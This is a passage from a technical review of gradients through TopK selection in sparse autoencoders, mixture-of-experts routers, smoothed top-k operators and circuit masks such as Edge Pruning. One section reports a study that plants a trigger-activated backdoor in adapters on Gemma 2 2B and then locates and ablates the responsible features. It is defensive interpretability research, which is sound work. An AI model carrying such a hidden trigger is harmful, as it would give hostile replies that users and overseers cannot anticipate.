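| Soft gate, τ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Soft gate, τ = 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 7.27 | 1.45 |
| Actual change | | 0 | | 4.3 |

The soft gate, unlike the identity, gives a larger derivative when the feature is close to being selected. It also reflects competition between features. In the earlier variant where y = z₁ and raising t past 2 lowers y, the identity derivative is 0, but the soft gate with τ = 1 gives −0.50 at t = 1.9, which has the right sign. The size of this derivative is arbitrary, however, because lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 makes it about eight times as large without changing the forward pass.

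Masiak and colleagues compared this gate with the plain mask and with a boundary gate, which takes the derivative of a sigmoid centered halfway between the kth score and the next. They tested all three on a single-layer adapter for Gemma 2 2B that selects 8 of 64 features at each of seven places. They trained each version to follow instructions and to give a fixed hostile reply whenever the prompt contained a trigger tag, a hidden behavior called a backdoor. The table gives results for two random seeds.

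| Backward pass | Backdoor works on triggered prompts | Loss on ordinary prompts | Features never selected, of 448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft gate | 96.6%, 99.2% | 1.1490, 1.1493 | 7, 4 |
| Mask | 95.0%, 99.7% | 1.1510, 1.1483 | 5, 2 |
| Boundary gate | 94.2%, 99.2% | 1.1484, 1.1495 | 1, 1 |

The three versions trained about equally well. Masiak and colleagues had adopted the soft gate to prevent unused features, but the plain mask left slightly fewer of them. That may not hold for a large SAE, where each feature is far less likely to be selected than in an adapter that keeps one in eight. Backward passes that give unselected features completely different gradients can thus produce nearly the same model, so for attribution, successful training is poor evidence that a substitute derivative describes those features correctly.

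### How the adapter's circuits fared under ablation

To find the features behind the backdoor, Masiak and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the coefficients after TopK, without the substitute gradient. The path runs from the coefficients' values on a prompt without the trigger to their values on the same prompt with it. Because they set the coefficients directly at every point, no adapter reselects features along the path, and TopK causes no jumps. A feature that is active only without the trigger can also receive credit, since its coefficient changes along the path.

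They then test how many of the top-ranked features make up a circuit. Ablating the circuit must remove the backdoor from every test prompt, and keeping only the circuit must preserve it to within sampling error. When a feature is set to zero, the edited adapter does not select another to replace it, so these tests measure effects without reselection at that adapter.

With adapters on nine layers of Gemma, the circuits typically contained 7.4% of the features. Ablating a circuit's features removed the backdoor but preserved 98% of fine-tuning's improvement in instruction-following. Ablating the same number of random features typically left the backdoor fully working.

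In some models, Masiak and colleagues knew roughly where the backdoor was, because they had let the poisoned examples update only certain features. When those were 8 of the 64 features in each adapter, 98% of a typical circuit lay inside this planted set, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With narrower planted sets, the share fell to about 40%, still far above chance.

The gradient ranking was worse at finding the smallest circuit. In earlier single-layer experiments, Masiak and colleagues also removed features one at a time and restored any feature whose removal made the rest fail either test. On the first of two prompt samples, circuits taken from the top of the gradient ranking were 1.3 to 10 times as large as those found by removal. On nine-layer adapters, neither approach was consistently better.

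These results support ordinary gradients with respect to coefficients, combined with interventions. They don't test the soft gate's gradients as attributions.

### Directional information and the rotation trick

*RT-TopKSAE* (2026) proposes another backward pass for TopK SAEs, called the rotation trick, which preserves angles at the selection boundary. The paper hypothesizes that unused features, features with mixed meanings and the existence of many equally valid dictionaries share a cause in the geometry of the gradient, because standard training loses directional information at the TopK step. It reports that SAEs trained with the rotation trick use more of their dictionary, separate features better and reconstruct activations about as well.

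The paper says that standard TopK training typically uses a straight-through estimator, whereas Masiak and colleagues say that TopK SAEs send gradients only to the selected values. In the second case, the gradient loses its components along unselected features, which usually changes its direction, but it is still the exact derivative for the current selection. It lacks information about other selections. Preserving an angle may be a helpful training bias, as *RT-TopKSAE* suggests, without recovering the effect of changing the selection. The paper says these properties should make better steering possible, which would need its own intervention test.

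### Gradients to inactive experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a substitute gradient can carry information that the ordinary one lacks entirely, namely what an unselected expert would have produced. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, compare two fine-tuning methods that differ in this respect. ESFT trains the router with gradients through the selected experts only:

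∇C ≈ Σ (∂C/∂h · Eᵢ(x)) · ∂gᵢ/∂w, summed over the selected experts

Here C is the loss, h the layer's output, gᵢ an expert's gate weight and w the router's parameters. DenseMixer (Yao et al., 2025) uses a straight-through estimator to approximate the updates for inactive experts as well. Extending the sum to these experts requires computing their outputs Eᵢ(x), which the model would otherwise skip.

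The factor ∂C/∂h · Eⱼ(x) is the first-order effect on the loss of adding a little of expert j's output to the layer. It is a true derivative for that intervention. At a switch from expert i to expert j with shared gate weight g, the loss changes by approximately

g · ∂C/∂h · (Eⱼ(x) − Eᵢ(x))

An analyst who knows that a switch will happen could therefore use these factors to estimate its effect, though the estimate would leave out curvature and later switches. But the router's gradient by itself doesn't indicate whether a switch will happen, and it can be nonzero for an expert that has no realistic chance of being selected for that token.

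The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of arithmetic and algebra problems after fine-tuning on the same data.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ESFT | DenseMixer | ExpertCondenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 56.4 | 56.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 65.3 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| OLMoE | 65.2 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 70.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.1 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 81.7 |

Counting six further comparisons on other training data, DenseMixer beat ESFT in all ten comparisons and ordinary fine-tuning in nine. He and colleagues call its gradients biased and say that the noise often harms performance, but in their own results DenseMixer usually helps. Their own method, in the last column, does better still. It keeps two experts selected for every token, so those two always receive ordinary gradients. More gradient can therefore improve training without a substitute derivative. None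 of these scores measures whether DenseMixer's gradient predicts the effect of running a particular expert.

A routing signal can improve a model without estimating the loss that each expert would produce. In *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Nahshan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) train a small extra layer to give each expert an error score, and rank experts with high scores lower. This raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on a Granite model and 0.5 on OLMoE, compared with a baseline of the same size. However, training only matches the weighted average of the active experts' scores to the token's actual loss. If two experts have equal weight and the loss is 2, scores of 2 and 2 fit as well as 1 and 3. Nahshan and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting a score as the loss the model would have had with that expert.

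Their error scores stay connected to the main computation, so gradients pass in both directions. A designer can instead put a stop-gradient on the selector's input and train the selector on a separate loss. The main loss then has zero gradient with respect to the selector's weights, even though those weights determine what the model runs. The selector's own loss does give a gradient, but this measures how well the selector matches its training target, and would indicate a causal effect on the output only if the target did.

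### Step functions over a model's parts

A circuit mask is a researcher's selection of parts of a trained model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero, on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit is a set of nodes, such as single neurons or attention channels. They held every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training data (mean ablation).

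The search gives each node a parameter τᵢ and keeps the node if τᵢ is positive. In the forward pass this is a step function H, so the value passed on is

x̄ᵢ + H(τᵢ) · (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where x̄ᵢ is the node's average. In the backward pass, the derivative of a sigmoid, σ′, replaces that of the step. If vᵢ is the value passed on and L the task loss, the parameter receives the gradient

σ′(τᵢ) · (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∂L/∂vᵢ

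The product of the last two factors is the attribution-patching estimate of the effect of changing the node from its average to its actual value within the current circuit. The search adds a penalty on circuit size, so a node stays only if keeping it seems to lower the loss enough to offset the penalty. A deleted node still receives a gradient and can return. Every forward pass runs a real ablation, whereas other mask methods make the forward pass smooth or random. The gradient is used only to choose which nodes to change next.

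Gao and colleagues found that ablating everything outside a finished circuit left the task loss at its target level, while ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance. At the same loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary dense models. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so extra text should dilute the signal. The full model did fail to close the brackets correctly on longer lists. This is stronger evidence than ablation alone because the prediction held on inputs that the search hadn't used.

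The search also left in a few nodes that had almost no effect on the loss, and the researchers removed them by hand. A positive mask parameter therefore doesn't prove that a node matters.

### Circuits that compensate for their own deletions

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) adapted the method to compare dense and pruned vision transformers. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang trained a mask over 74,160 nodes to reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belongs to the class. On test sets where half the images showed the class, the circuits agreed with their models about 90% of the time, compared with at most 68% for random circuits of the same size.

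Some of a circuit's apparent success can come from the deletions themselves. Removing nodes shrinks the activations entering a normalization layer, which then amplifies what remains, so a few nodes can compensate for the missing ones. Zhang prevented this by never letting the layer divide by less than it does in the full model. Without that limit, the measured fidelity of the dense model's circuits fell from 0.78 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Zhang also cites Drori's finding that learned masks can produce circuits that follow rules the model doesn't use.

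The mask parameters did not rank nodes reliably. Zhang trimmed circuits by dropping the nodes with the lowest values until fidelity reached a given level. On the dense model, new masks trained with twice the size penalty reached the same fidelity with about 7 percentage points fewer of the model's nodes, a large difference given that the average dense circuit in the main comparison held 15% of the nodes. The order of the training images also affected the result. Presenting all images of the class first, instead of shuffling them, widened the gap between a heavily pruned model's circuits and the dense model's from 1.5 to 6.1 points.

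Yet the circuits did identify what the classes depend on. Zhang deleted 70% of the dense model's weights without retraining, then restored only those that connected nodes within one class's circuit. Summed over classes, this undid 93% of the damage for one pruning method and 81% for another. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, from random nodes or from similarly scored weights undid at most 42%. For American alligators, deleting the weights reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights returned it to 92%.

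Zhang also chose weights by five class-specific importance scores, four of them based on gradients. The weights chosen by the best score undid 65% and 66% of the damage for the two pruning methods, compared with 95% and 82% for the same number of weights from the circuits. A search that uses approximate gradients but runs a hard ablation at every step can therefore find important weights better than a one-time gradient ranking. This result validates the circuits as sets, but does not show that the substitute gradient for any one node equals the effect of deleting it.

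### Using a training signal as an attribution

Training can work with a wrong derivative because the next forward pass applies the hard rule again. If an update selects a harmful feature, the loss rises and later updates can reverse it. An attribution score is a single derivative that no later step corrects, so the substitute derivative has to be accurate.

An identity backward pass fails this requirement when most features are far from the cutoff. In Li's main pair of SAEs, 32,752 features are unselected at each position, but an intervention that changes the selection replaces only about two. The identity pass gives a nonzero gradient to any other unselected feature whose decoder direction would affect the output, even though a small change in that feature's score would have no effect. Multiplying the gradient by a window around the cutoff would remove most of these false positives. The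 boundary gate does this, but it treats the cutoff as a constant, so it leaves out the feature that would be displaced.

The size of a windowed derivative depends on the width of the window, as with the soft gate's temperature. A path can remove this dependence. Let t rise from 0 to 3 in the two-score network, and use the derivative

3m₂ + (3t − 2) · K((t − 2)/ε)/ε

The first term is the ordinary gradient, and the second spreads the switch over a window around t = 2. Integrating from 0 to 3 gives 3 for the first term and 4 for the second, because 3t − 2 averages 4 over the window. The total is 7, the actual change in y. Ordinary integrated gradients give 3, and the identity gives 9, as would leaving out the displaced feature.

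The window's width cancels here, as long as several sampling points fall inside the window. With 200 points between 0 and 3, the spacing is 0.015, so a window of 0.01 could contain none of them. The calculation also requires knowing where the tie is and which feature will leave the selection. In a deep model with many selections, finding these ties may take as much work as measuring the outputs on either side of them.

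Apparently no one has published a test of whether the straight-through gradient for an unselected feature or expert predicts the effect of switching it on. The available evidence concerns better training, successful ablations of finished circuits, and attributions that use ordinary coefficient gradients. Yoon and colleagues and Xu and colleagues have measured the effects of many expert replacements. Ranking the same replacements by straight-through gradients would show how well the gradients agree with the measured effects, especially if the test separated experts near the cutoff from those far below it.

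## Smoothed top-k operators and learned feature subsets

Unlike a straight-through estimator, a relaxation also replaces the hard rule in the forward pass, so items that TopK would drop can enter the computation with fractional weights. Its gradient is a true derivative, but of the relaxed network, which gives different outputs from the original.

### The effect of the temperature

In the two-score network, the first score is 2, the second is t, and y = z₁ + 3z₂. A simple relaxation gives the second feature the weight

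w = σ((t − 2)/τ)

where σ is the logistic function and τ is the temperature. The first feature gets the remaining 1 − w. The output is then y = 2(1 − w) + 3tw, with the derivative

dy/dt = 3w + (3t − 2) · w(1 − w)/τ

The first term appears because the second feature now contributes a fraction w of its value even when TopK would drop it. The second term equals the soft gate's derivative from the previous section.

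| τ | y at t = 1.9 | Derivative at t = 1.9 | Predicted change in y, t from 1.9 to 2.1 | Actual change in the relaxed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.76 | 2.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 8.08 | 1.62 | 2.15 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 4.30 |
| Hard rule | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

Lowering the temperature brings the relaxed network closer to the original, but it also shrinks the derivative at t = 1.9 toward zero. *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (2025) lists converging to the hard rule at low temperature as a desirable property of these operators. Any operator with this property has the same problem away from a tie. No intermediate temperature solves the problem here, because predicting the change of 4.3 requires a derivative of 21.5, and the derivative at t = 1.9 never exceeds about 8.8.

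The temperature can also change which feature looks more important. In a second network, the unselected feature has a score of 1.5 and is multiplied by six in the output instead of three. At τ = 1, its derivative is 3.91, larger than the 2.35 in the first network. At τ = 0.1, it is 0.51, far smaller than the first network's 8.08. The original models have no temperature, so they provide no basis for choosing between the two rankings.

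Integrated gradients are less sensitive to this choice. The relaxed network is continuous, so completeness holds for it. Along the path from t = 0 to t = 3, the attributions sum to 5.36 at τ = 1 and 7.00 at τ = 0.1, compared with a change of 7 in the original network's output. The path needs several sampling points close to t = 2, as with the window around a tie in the previous section.

### Four ways to smooth a selection

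With more than two scores, a relaxation has to spread a total weight of k over all the items. Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, use a construction by Plötz and Roth that applies a softmax k times. Starting from scores αᵢ(1), round j computes

aᵢ(j) = exp(αᵢ(j)/τ) / Σₘ exp(αₘ(j)/τ)

αᵢ(j+1) = αᵢ(j) + log(1 − aᵢ(j))

The final weight of item i is the sum of aᵢ(j) over the k rounds. If an item takes nearly all the weight in one round, its score drops sharply for the next, so another item can take most of the weight. Every item gets some weight, and gradients reach every score. Xie and Ermon prove that the weights have the same order as the scores if τ is at least 1. Below that, the order can reverse. For example, with two items, k = 2 and τ = 0.4, an item with score 1 gets weight 1.05 and an item with score 2 gets 0.95.

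Pietruszka, Borchmann and Graliński (2021), in *Successive Halving Top-k Operator*, replace the k rounds of a repeated softmax with a tournament that blends pairs of candidates until k remain. In their tests, the tournament approximated the hard top-k result more closely than the repeated softmax. It still contains a discrete choice, because it sorts the scores to decide the pairs.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport*, treat selection as a shipping problem. Each of n scores xᵢ holds 1/n of the total mass, and a plan Γ sends this mass to two destinations, 0 and 1. To select the k largest scores, destination 1 must receive exactly k/n. Shipping costs the squared distance, so the cheapest plan sends the k largest scores there and the rest to 0. Adding an entropy term to the cost makes the plan smooth:

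minimize Σ Cᵢⱼ Γᵢⱼ + ε Σ Γᵢⱼ log Γᵢⱼ

With two destinations, the solution simplifies to

wᵢ = σ((2xᵢ − c)/ε)

where c is a shared cutoff that makes the weights add up to k. For two scores and k = 1, this is the formula in the example above, with ε as the temperature. A repeated softmax also reduces to that formula when k = 1.

Because all items share the cutoff, each weight depends on every score:

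∂wᵢ/∂xⱼ = (2/ε) · (vᵢ · [i = j] − vᵢvⱼ / Σₘ vₘ), with vᵢ = wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)

Every entry of this matrix is nonzero, and so is every weight. The off-diagonal entries are negative because raising one score lowers every other item's weight. *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization* (2026) uses a matrix of the same form to train a model that picks k assets.

Xie and colleagues also bound the error in the plan. In terms of the weights, it is at most

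ε · (ln n + ln 2) / (gap between the kth score and the next)

The bound is weakest near a tie, where selections are most likely to change. On Li's public SAEs, the gap between the last selected score and the first unselected one was typically around 0.01. At that gap, with 32,768 features, the bound guarantees a total error below 0.1 only if ε is below about 0.00009.

A third construction adds random noise to the scores, applies the hard rule and averages the resulting masks. Beyer and Dai (2022), in *Weakly-Supervised End-to-End CAD Retrieval to Scan Objects*, use it to learn which computer-aided design models match scanned furniture. If m(p) is the hard mask at scores p, and Z is a vector of independent standard normal noise, the weights and their derivatives are

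w = E[m(p + σZ)]

∂wᵢ/∂pⱼ = E[mᵢ(p + σZ) · Zⱼ] / σ

Here σ is the size of the noise. The derivative formula never differentiates the mask. Each weight is the probability that the rule selects the item after the noise is added, so in theory it is never exactly zero for an unselected item, and gradients reach every score. In practice, the average covers a limited number of samples, so an item that no sample selects gets a weight of exactly zero, with a zero derivative with respect to every score. Beyer and Dai use σ = 0.05 and 1,000 samples. An item that every sample selects should have derivatives near zero, but at these settings the estimates have a random error of about 1/(0.05 × √1,000) ≈ 0.63.

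Sander and colleagues designed the fourth construction to produce exact zeros. Consider all lists of n weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. They form a solid shape, a special case of the permutahedron, whose corners are the hard masks. TopK picks the corner y with the largest value of x · y. Sander and colleagues subtract a penalty that moves the best point away from the corner when scores are close:

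w = argmax over y of x · y − (λ/p) Σ |yᵢ|ᵖ

For p = 2, the weight rises linearly as wᵢ = (xᵢ − c)/λ, clipped to stay between 0 and 1. For p = 4/3, the weight follows a curve that flattens as it reaches zero, and the resulting operator is described as differentiable everywhere.

Items well below the cutoff get a weight of exactly 0, and items well above it get exactly 1. Gradients flow only among the items with fractional weights, where raising one item's score lowers the weights of the others. In the two-score network with p = 2, the derivative at t = 1.9 is 10.0 for λ = 0.2 and exactly 0 for λ = 0.05. The operator therefore gives no gradient to features that have no realistic chance of being selected, but λ determines which features those are.

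| Construction | Weights of unselected items | Scores that receive gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated softmax | Small, never zero | All |
| Optimal transport with entropy | Small, never zero | All |
| Average over random noise | Never zero in theory, often zero in a finite sample | All in theory, with sampling error |
| Sparse p-norm | Exactly zero beyond a set distance | Only those of items with fractional weights |

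Several newer operators aim to reduce the computation these methods require. *Fast LapSum* (2026) keeps the weights' sum at exactly k, runs in average time proportional to the number of items, and handles millions of them. It reports that the 2025 operator for recommendation systems is similarly fast but relaxes the requirement on the sum. If the sum isn't fixed, one weight can rise without lowering the others, so the gradient may understate displacement. *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (2026) goes through the items one at a time, choosing whether to take or skip each, and smooths the maximum used to make that choice.

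### A gradient without competition

Beyer and Dai found an error in the published code for the noise-based operator. The backward pass left out the off-diagonal entries of the derivative matrix, as if each score affected only its own item's weight. They report that the error made training impossible in their setting, and published a corrected version.

The missing entries represent the competition between items. In the relaxed two-score network at t = 1.9 and τ = 0.1, raising t increases the second feature's weight and lowers the first feature's by the same amount. The first feature's decrease contributes −3.93 to the derivative, which would be 12.0 instead of 8.08 without that term.

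The error is more serious in the variant where y = z₁, because t then affects the output only through displacement. The correct derivative is −3.93, but the faulty code would give 0. The mistake doesn't affect the forward pass, so comparing outputs wouldn't reveal it. An analyst could find it by nudging one score and comparing the changes in all the weights with the computed derivatives, using the same noise samples for both runs.

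### Average sensitivity

Adding noise also gives a smoothed gradient a precise causal meaning, provided that the analyst averages outputs instead of masks. Let F(p) be the output of the hard network at scores p. The average output under noise and its gradient are

F̄(p) = E[F(p + σZ)]

∇F̄(p) = E[F(p + σZ) · Z] / σ

This gradient is the rate at which the average output changes when a score rises by the same small amount in every noisy run. An experimenter can measure it by intervening on the original network, without any relaxation.

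Suppose that in the two-score network only t is noisy, with an average of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second feature is selected in about 16% of runs, and the density of scores at the tie is 2.42. The gradient of the average output is therefore 3 × 0.159 + 4 × 2.42 ≈ 10.2, while the derivative in any single run is either 0 or 3. If t rises by 0.01 in every run, the output stays the same in most of them, rises by 0.03 in about 16%, and jumps by about 4 in roughly 2.4%.

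Like the threshold gradient for JumpReLU, this is an average that doesn't describe any single prompt. The analyst also needs to justify the choice of noise, for example by pointing to how much a feature's score varies across paraphrases of a prompt.

Averaging the masks and then running the network once generally gives a different answer from running it with each mask and averaging the outputs. Suppose both scores are 2, k = 1, and the output is z₁z₂. The hard rule keeps only one feature, so every run gives 0. With weights of ½, both coefficients are 1 and the output is 1, because the relaxed network combines two features that the original never uses together. Beyer and Dai avoid this problem because their loss is linear in the mask, but the later layers of a language model are not linear.

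The papers behind these four constructions use them to train models. There seems to be no published study that smooths a trained model's own selection and tests the resulting attributions against interventions.

The objection about an arbitrary temperature is weaker for a model that uses a relaxation from the start. Sander and colleagues trained an image model whose router used their sparse operator with p = 2. In a single run, it reached better validation accuracy than the same model with a hard router, but the run took 15 hours instead of 10. If such a model keeps the relaxed router after training, λ is part of the model, and an ordinary gradient correctly describes how the routing weights respond to small changes.

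### Choosing words as an explanation

A relaxation can also help to find an explanation without becoming part of the model it explains. Xie and Ermon trained an explainer network to pick the k words of a film review that best account for a sentiment model's verdict. The training objective, from an earlier method called L2X, is

maximize E[log q(S ⊙ X)]

where X is the review, S is a mask chosen by the explainer, and q is another network that predicts the sentiment model's output from the chosen words. The product S ⊙ X sets the other words to zero.

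The relaxed mask lets gradients from q train the explainer. To explore different choices, Xie and Ermon add Gumbel noise to the log-weights of the words. Taking the k largest values is then equivalent to drawing k words one after another without replacement. L2X instead makes k independent draws, so it can pick the same word twice and end up with fewer than k distinct words.

Post-hoc accuracy measures how often the sentiment model makes the same prediction from the selected text as from the full text. On a large set of reviews, the new method raised it from 90.7% to 91.7% when selecting words and from 82.9% to 83.2% when selecting sentences. In one example, the new method kept all six words of the review "read the book forget the movie". L2X dropped some of them even though it was allowed ten, and the sentiment model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52.

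As with the circuit masks in the previous section, the gradient only guides the search, and running the sentiment model on the chosen words tests the result. But the test replaces the other words with zeros, so a change in the prediction could be partly due to the unnatural input.

### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, applied a similar idea to the connections inside a language model. An edge carries one component's output to the input of a later component. Each edge has a mask z between 0 and 1, and component i receives

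Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ], summed over earlier components j

Here yⱼ is the component's output on the original prompt, and ỹⱼ is its output on a corrupted prompt, which is changed slightly so that it has a different correct answer. Removing an edge therefore replaces the information on it instead of deleting it.

The masks follow the hard-concrete distribution, which is an alternative to a fixed top-k. For each edge, training draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and in the usual form computes

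s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + log α) / β)

z = 1.2s − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

Training adjusts the parameter α. Stretching s slightly beyond [0, 1] and then clipping it to that interval lets the mask be exactly 0 or 1. With the standard β = 0.66 and log α = 0, the mask is exactly 0 in 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%. Those draws pass no gradient from the output to α, but each step draws new noise, so the same edge may receive a gradient at the next step. A penalty on circuit size also contributes a gradient to every α. After training, a threshold turns each mask into 0 or 1.

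Bhaskar and colleagues compared the method with attribution patching and with ACDC, which tests removing one edge at a time. GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Each circuit left out about 96.6% of the edges. The table gives the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, where lower is better, and the time in seconds.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | KL, 100,000 examples | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
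|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | not run | 18,783 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 3.78 | 21 | 12,260 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2,756 | 3,042 |

Attribution patching scores each edge with the rest of the model intact, so it doesn't account for how an edge's importance changes when other edges are removed. Edge Pruning instead optimizes all the masks together, and it recovered the exact circuits of two small models compiled from known programs. Gao and colleagues, who use hard masks in the forward pass and substitute derivatives in the backward pass, found much smaller circuits by learning masks than by ranking nodes by gradient attribution.

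The largest test ran CodeLlama-13B, which has almost 3.9 million edges at this level of detail, on logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". A circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.25% of the prompts correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit and the full model gave the same answer on only 90% of prompts, so some of their mistakes differ despite their similar accuracy. A second circuit, for prompts that included worked examples, had 1,464 edges and shared 653 of them with the first. These shared edges alone answered 72.5% and 68.25% of the two kinds of prompt correctly, which suggests that the model uses some of the same connections for both.

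### Later mask methods

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) puts hard-concrete masks on whole layers, attention heads and single neurons at once. On the task with two names, its GPT-2 circuit dropped half the feedforward layers and well over half the feedforward neurons. Edge Pruning dropped none, though it has no masks for single neurons. The new method used about a fifth of Edge Pruning's memory and an eighth of its time, and it also ran on Llama 3.1 8B.

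The smaller circuits matched the model less closely. Their KL divergence was 0.466, compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning, and was also higher on the two other tasks. Accuracy was about the same, at 95.8% and 95.2%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that node masks also don't show which of the remaining parts pass information to each other.

DiscoGP learns masks for both edges and individual weights. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) extends DiscoGP from text to speech models and draws the masks from a related distribution, the Gumbel-sigmoid.

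All these methods must turn their masks into a hard selection. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) sets the Edge Pruning threshold to remove about 98% of edges, and notes that this doesn't guarantee a connected path from input to output. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites earlier findings that a circuit can depend heavily on the performance measure and the tolerated loss. It proposes keeping a number for every edge instead of a yes-or-no decision.

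### What a working subset establishes

A successful circuit is sufficient in the sense that it preserves the output when everything outside it takes a chosen replacement value. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits, lists zero, the average and a value from another input as the usual replacements.

The choice of replacement values can decide which parts belong to the circuit. Suppose the output is z₁z₂, where z₁ is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and z₂ is 5 on both. If removed parts take their values from the corrupted prompt, z₁ alone is sufficient, because z₂ stays at 5 and the output stays at 15. If removed parts are set to zero, removing z₂ reduces the output to 0, so the circuit needs both. A circuit found with corrupted prompts therefore explains what differs between the two prompts and leaves out what they share.

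Haider and colleagues prefer replacement values from corrupted prompts because zeros and averages produce unusual activations, which a trained mask may exploit to create a new solution. DiscoGP uses zeros. On the task with two names, its circuit favored the correct name more than twice as strongly as Edge Pruning's did, but it behaved very differently from the full model, with a KL divergence of 6.687. The methods differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement values.

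A sufficient circuit also isn't always necessary. If the output is the larger of z₁ and z₂, and both equal 3, either one is sufficient, so a penalty on circuit size will tend to keep only one. Deleting that one from the full model doesn't change the output, because the other is still there. Testing necessity requires ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact, as Gao and colleagues and Masiak and colleagues did. Like a transcoder, a circuit can also match the model's outputs through different steps from the model's own, a risk that Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge.

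GPT-2, CodeLlama and Llama have no TopK step of their own, so these results don't show how learned masks behave when a replacement value changes which experts a router selects.
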